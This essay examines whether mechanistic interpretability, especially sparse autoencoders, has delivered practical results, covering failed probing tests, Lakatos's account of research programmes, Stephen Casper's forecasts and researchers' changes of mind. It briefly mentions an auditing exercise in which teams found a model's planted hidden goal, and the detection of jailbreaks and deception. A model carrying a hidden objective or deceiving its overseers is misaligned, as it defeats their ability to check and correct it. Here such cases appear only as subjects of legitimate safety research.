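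In the 1840s, for example, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's laws, gave up the assumption that astronomers had found all the planets, and calculated where a missing one would have to be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune about one degree from where Le Verrier had predicted. He later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed. In that case the error was in Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein replaced in 1915.

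DeepMind's researchers had predicted that a probe restricted to a few latents would beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. The prediction rested on at least four assumptions, and someone who accepts that it failed can reject any of them:

| Assumption | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| The dictionary had learned the model's concepts well | Better dictionaries might pass the test |
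| Harmful intent is a simple combination of a few of those concepts | The task was a poor match for the method |
| Sorting prompts is a fair measure of a dictionary's value | Dictionaries could still be good at finding problems nobody has described |
| Models have clean concepts for a dictionary to find | The search for a complete list of features may be hopeless |

Researchers can check some assumptions separately. Training the dictionaries on conversations had closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues found that restarting some of the latents, or adding the probe's own prompts to the training data, made no significant difference. These results made it less plausible that unsuitable training data explained the whole failure. But they wrote that it is extremely hard to tell whether a flaw in dictionaries is fundamental or fixable.

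Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels discussed their negative results on 113 classification tasks in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. A commenter, like Marks, thought that even an ideal dictionary might have lost to an ordinary classifier. Every task used the same layer of the model, which may not represent some of the concepts directly. Judging whether one sentence follows from another may not correspond to a simple concept at any layer. An ordinary classifier can compensate by combining many weak clues.

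A respondent agreed that the results hardly matter to someone who wants dictionaries only for discovery, but added that dictionaries are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and not the ones people care about. The two could agree on a likely cause and still disagree about how much the failure mattered.

In his exchange with Nanda, Marks sorted the negative results by what they counted against. Poor reconstructions count against sparse autoencoders specifically. The success of semantic search in his own hidden-goal exercise counts almost entirely against the need for interpretability, because it showed people could understand the training data more easily than he had realised. When a linear probe finds the same flaws in a dataset as a dictionary does, the result counts mostly in favour of another interpretability method.

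Potts accepts criticism of particular techniques but sees very little room to argue that interpretability itself is unhelpful. He is probably right if "interpretability" includes any informal analysis of how models work. But hardly any experiment could count against interpretability defined that broadly, so his claim does little to support the much narrower hope of fully explaining a model.

### Did the repairs predict anything new?

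The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested in 1970 how to tell a reasonable defence of a theory from an excuse. He thought scientists normally protect the core of a research programme by changing the assumptions around it. He called a programme progressive if these changes predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures afterwards. For example, an unknown planet was a reasonable first guess to explain the unexpected orbits of both Uranus and Mercury, but it led to a discovery, Neptune, only in the case of Uranus.

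By this standard, the ambitious programme has made some real progress. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers suggested that the main remaining problems were engineering and scale, and a year later they found readable latents in a commercial model. Researchers then added transcoders and used the resulting graphs to infer, correctly, that replacing Texas with California would make the model answer "Sacramento". The best example comes from weight-sparse training, where researchers used a circuit for counting brackets to predict a mistake that nobody had looked for, and which ordinary models also made.

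Other repairs were less successful. Researchers developed a series of new autoencoder designs to fix poor reconstructions, and the reconstructions improved. If these designs had also come closer to a model's real concepts, probes built on them should have improved too, but Kantamneni and Engels found at most a marginal improvement, which was not statistically significant. The successes also concern single mechanisms, so they provide little evidence about whether the explained pieces will ever form a nearly complete account. ARC has not managed to explain a 432-parameter network, which suggests that they might not.

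The pragmatic programme has also adjusted its claims. Smith and colleagues were pessimistic about dictionaries, except for investigating mysterious failures. OpenAI's "toxic persona" finding supported this exception within three months, which suggests it was more than a way to avoid being wrong. Later results from Karvonen and colleagues, on odd behaviour that nobody had planted, are less favourable.

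A more doubtful adjustment is to change what counts as interpretability. DeepMind's team did not count the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as mechanistic interpretability, and Marks does not count a linear probe used only as a classifier. Both choices are defensible. But a skeptic who adopts them is hard to prove wrong, because any internal method simple enough to work well no longer counts. Optimists, in turn, are tempted to count every useful measurement of activations as a success for reverse-engineering.

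The pragmatists' central prediction, that progress on today's proxy tasks will help with dangerous systems later, has barely been tested. One of their favourite methods, reading a model's written reasoning, is already becoming less reliable. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Nanda and Gao, argues that each camp gets something important right and misses something. It says the pragmatists are right that progress has to be grounded in actual behaviour and data.

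Lakatos thought a degenerating programme could recover, and he set no deadline for abandoning one, so a scientist could reasonably stay with it while admitting that it was behind. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that scientists cannot use a standard without a time limit to decide when to stop. Much like Lakatos, Kantamneni and Engels consider it reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious form of sparse autoencoder, since many scientific advances took years to produce results, as long as nobody confuses that hope with a belief that current sparse autoencoders work well.

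### Two researchers, one failed test

Bayes' rule shows how much two careful people can still disagree after seeing the same result. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Before a probing test that ends in failure, two researchers both give interpretability a 60% chance of success. Both think the test is 90% likely to fail if interpretability will not succeed. They disagree only about *r*, the chance that the test fails even though interpretability will succeed. The first sets *r* at 70% because he thinks a very good dictionary could easily fail this particular test. The second sets it at 20% because he thinks a good dictionary should pass.

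chance of success after the failure = 0.6 × r ÷ (0.6 × r + 0.4 × 0.9)

For the first researcher this is 0.42 ÷ 0.78, or about 54%. For the second it is 0.12 ÷ 0.48, or 25%. Neither made a reasoning error. The first would need six independent failures of this kind to reach the 25% that the second reached after one.

The first researcher is still open to evidence, since a successful test would have raised their estimate from 60% to about 82%. It would have raised the second researcher's to about 92%. There is reason to be wary of the claim that the failure was equally likely either way. Someone who believes this can ignore the failure, but could not have cited a success as support.

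The calculation constrains researchers only if they choose *r* before they see the result. Someone who starts at 20% and switches to 70% after the failure keeps a high estimate despite it. Sometimes the switch is justified, because a failure can reveal a flaw in the test. Smith and colleagues wrote afterwards that they had become less confident in their original argument for why a probe on a few readable latents should generalise better. An outsider has trouble telling such an honest correction from an excuse unless the researchers recorded their expectations beforehand.

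### Ten predictions about one paper

Casper did record his. On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, he made ten predictions about what the company's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. The full list appears on a forecasting site where people bet play money, in Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. In simplified form, it was:

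| What the paper would do | Casper's probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a latent look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| 2. Change the model's behaviour with hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes |
| 3. Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4. Fine-tune a model through its dictionary and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
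| 5. Show that running a model through its dictionary removes unforeseen harmful abilities | 20% | No |
| 6. Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was present in the dictionary's training data | 25% | No |
| 7. Find and fix a new fault that was absent from that data | 5% | No |
| 8. Use high reconstruction error to spot anomalies, such as jailbreaks | 15% | No |
| 9. Train the model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
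| 10. Make arbitrary edits that nobody had picked to suit the dictionary | 5% | No |

Casper expected the first three because earlier papers had done similar things. He thought the rest less likely, and for several of them he wanted to see dictionaries compete with other methods. In *EIS XIII* (2024), written the day Anthropic's paper came out, he judged that Anthropic had done the first three and none of the other seven, which put all ten of his forecasts on the right side of 50%.

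He nevertheless thought the paper had fallen short. He gave it 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and subtracted *p* points for each thing it did not do, where *p* was the probability he had assigned to the paper doing it. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the seven failures subtracted exactly 1, for a total of −0.74.

This score is the number of predictions that came true minus the number Casper expected, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. If the seven harder predictions were independent, his probabilities implied about a 33% chance that none of them would come true. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that the paper was a disappointment.

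Casper's argument about practical usefulness was much stronger. A commenter asked why Anthropic's steering experiments did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that a better experiment would use the dictionary to make a predetermined list of edits, then compare the results with those of other editing methods. He acknowledged that a fair comparison would be difficult because a dictionary takes so much computing power to build. He also wrote that he did not consider research on sparse autoencoders misguided.

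The Manifold question was whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* came out within that year, on 13 March 2025. The exercise came close to Casper's sixth and seventh predictions, but the teams had to find the hidden goal, not fix it. The market's creator presumed that fewer than eight had happened and resolved it as "no" in June 2025. This is weak evidence for the skeptics, because the answer would have been "no" even if four of the seven harder predictions had come true.

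### Other forecasts

Casper, one of the field's best-known critics, had become more optimistic by October 2024, when he wrote that interpretability might be on the verge of becoming useful. Nanda had recently posted a question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, about whether dictionaries would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. Forecasters put the chance at 63%, which Casper thought was too low. Five months later, Nanda's team published its negative result.

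Casper also made eight new predictions about the next paper on sparse autoencoders from Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. A DeepMind researcher objected that the outcome would depend on how a team divided its findings into papers, because a team with a good result on any one of the eight would probably publish it separately. The researcher recommended predictions with dates instead, and Casper agreed that this was a good point.

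Most other commitments are looser. One commenter on *EIS XIII* said they would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on evaluating how robust its approach was. The hidden-goal exercise and the first attribution graphs both appeared within that time, and the work on graphs included measurements of how well they matched the model. Optimists and skeptics could still disagree about whether this progress was significant.

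In July 2024 Anthropic published Olah's note "The Next Five Hurdles", which shows that leading optimists were discussing the field's open problems before most of the negative results appeared and did not invent them later as excuses. But the list does not specify when people should conclude that the hurdles cannot be cleared. Amodei's target has a date, 2027, but he attached no numbers to "reliably" and "most". Smith and colleagues did not say how much progress on the core problems of dictionaries would bring them back to the subject.

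### Who changed their mind

On narrower questions, people on both sides changed their minds. Kantamneni and Engels had published more favourable early results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a few months before their final paper, and write that they "really wanted SAEs to win". But promising results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a strong baseline. For example, SAEs seemed to be ahead on some very noisy datasets only when the researchers picked the best scores on the test data. The advantage disappeared when they had to choose a method beforehand using separate validation data. They gave up the claim that current dictionaries help in such conditions, but still hoped that a future form might.

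Nanda changed both his expectations and the question he asked. He says in his talk that he used to ask whether he was on track to find a complete, interpretable decomposition of a model, and now asks, "what can we do with this technique?" Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, summarised his view as that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", partly because competition may push companies to deploy human-level systems before anyone can understand them deeply. According to the same summary, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help, provided that other safeguards fill the gaps.

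Marks became less confident that interpretability often beats other methods, but he still thought it could help where no data distinguishes between two explanations of a model's behaviour.

Some skeptics became more optimistic. Segerie later reviewed his 2023 essay claim by claim and wrote that sparse autoencoders had surprised him. Friends of his had tried the idea without success, and he now thought he had been too confident that it would fail. He said that listing a model's features might be possible after all, and that he had slightly overstated the difficulty of detecting deception with interpretability when he called it "out of reach". He also thought he had probably been wrong to fear that successful interpretability would do harm by making AI more capable. But he still could not name a mechanistic method that beat ordinary ones on a realistic task, and he still ranked coordination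 and slower AI development above interpretability.

Cammarata also reversed his view on superposition, although this made him more hopeful about understanding whole networks. Most of the people who changed their minds had made a claim that an experiment could contradict within a year or two. There is no date by which an experiment could be expected to contradict the claim that researchers will eventually understand a model almost completely, or the claim that they never will.

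### Careers, funding and company interests

Researchers may also have reasons besides evidence to keep their views. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, argues that academic publishing does too little to reward practical value. A paper can succeed because its method is new, without showing that the method is useful, while reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability lead to action, 21.8% of submitted papers received at least one review that flagged the work as insufficiently actionable.

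Orgad and colleagues say that other areas of machine learning have similar problems, but that new methods there usually have to show gains on an established benchmark. Interpretability has had no agreed equivalent. Most of its methods also need access to a model's weights, so outside researchers often cannot test them on the commercial systems that matter most for safety.

Casper criticized Anthropic more pointedly, wondering whether "safety washing" explained its approach better than practical safety work did. That is, its research might serve to make the company look responsible. He objected to its promotional posts and to its publishing outside peer review. He also thought its presentation had helped spread the false belief that researchers had solved interpretability. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had solved the problem of AI's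 opacity, and had made a similar claim in a letter to President Biden. The programmer John Carmack, who signed the letter, later admitted that the claim was false.

Several commenters blamed Andreessen Horowitz, not Anthropic, because Anthropic's researchers had openly described how much they did not understand. Casper agreed that Olah and his colleagues did this well, but thought that broad claims about "interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misunderstanding. His suspicion about motives was never confirmed. Peer review might not have fixed the problem he cared about most, if Orgad and colleagues are right that reviewers seldom insist on practical results.

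Skeptics can have interests too. Hendrycks recommended an approach he had helped develop, and Segerie co-founded an organisation to do the kind of safety work he preferred. But several people reached conclusions that did not suit them. DeepMind's team criticised a method it had invested heavily in, Kantamneni and Engels reported the opposite of what they had hoped, and Segerie conceded some points in favour of a field he had told people to leave.

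The subject's appeal probably matters too. Segerie found that even a rough introduction to interpretability interested his students more than carefully prepared sessions on AI's risks, so he taught it early in his course to get their attention. Nanda told Wiblin that the field is probably too popular compared with other AI safety work. This appeal can keep attracting talented people while the field's practical results are still in doubt. If the field seldom rewards them for testing a method against a simpler one, the argument has to depend mostly on the few studies that do.
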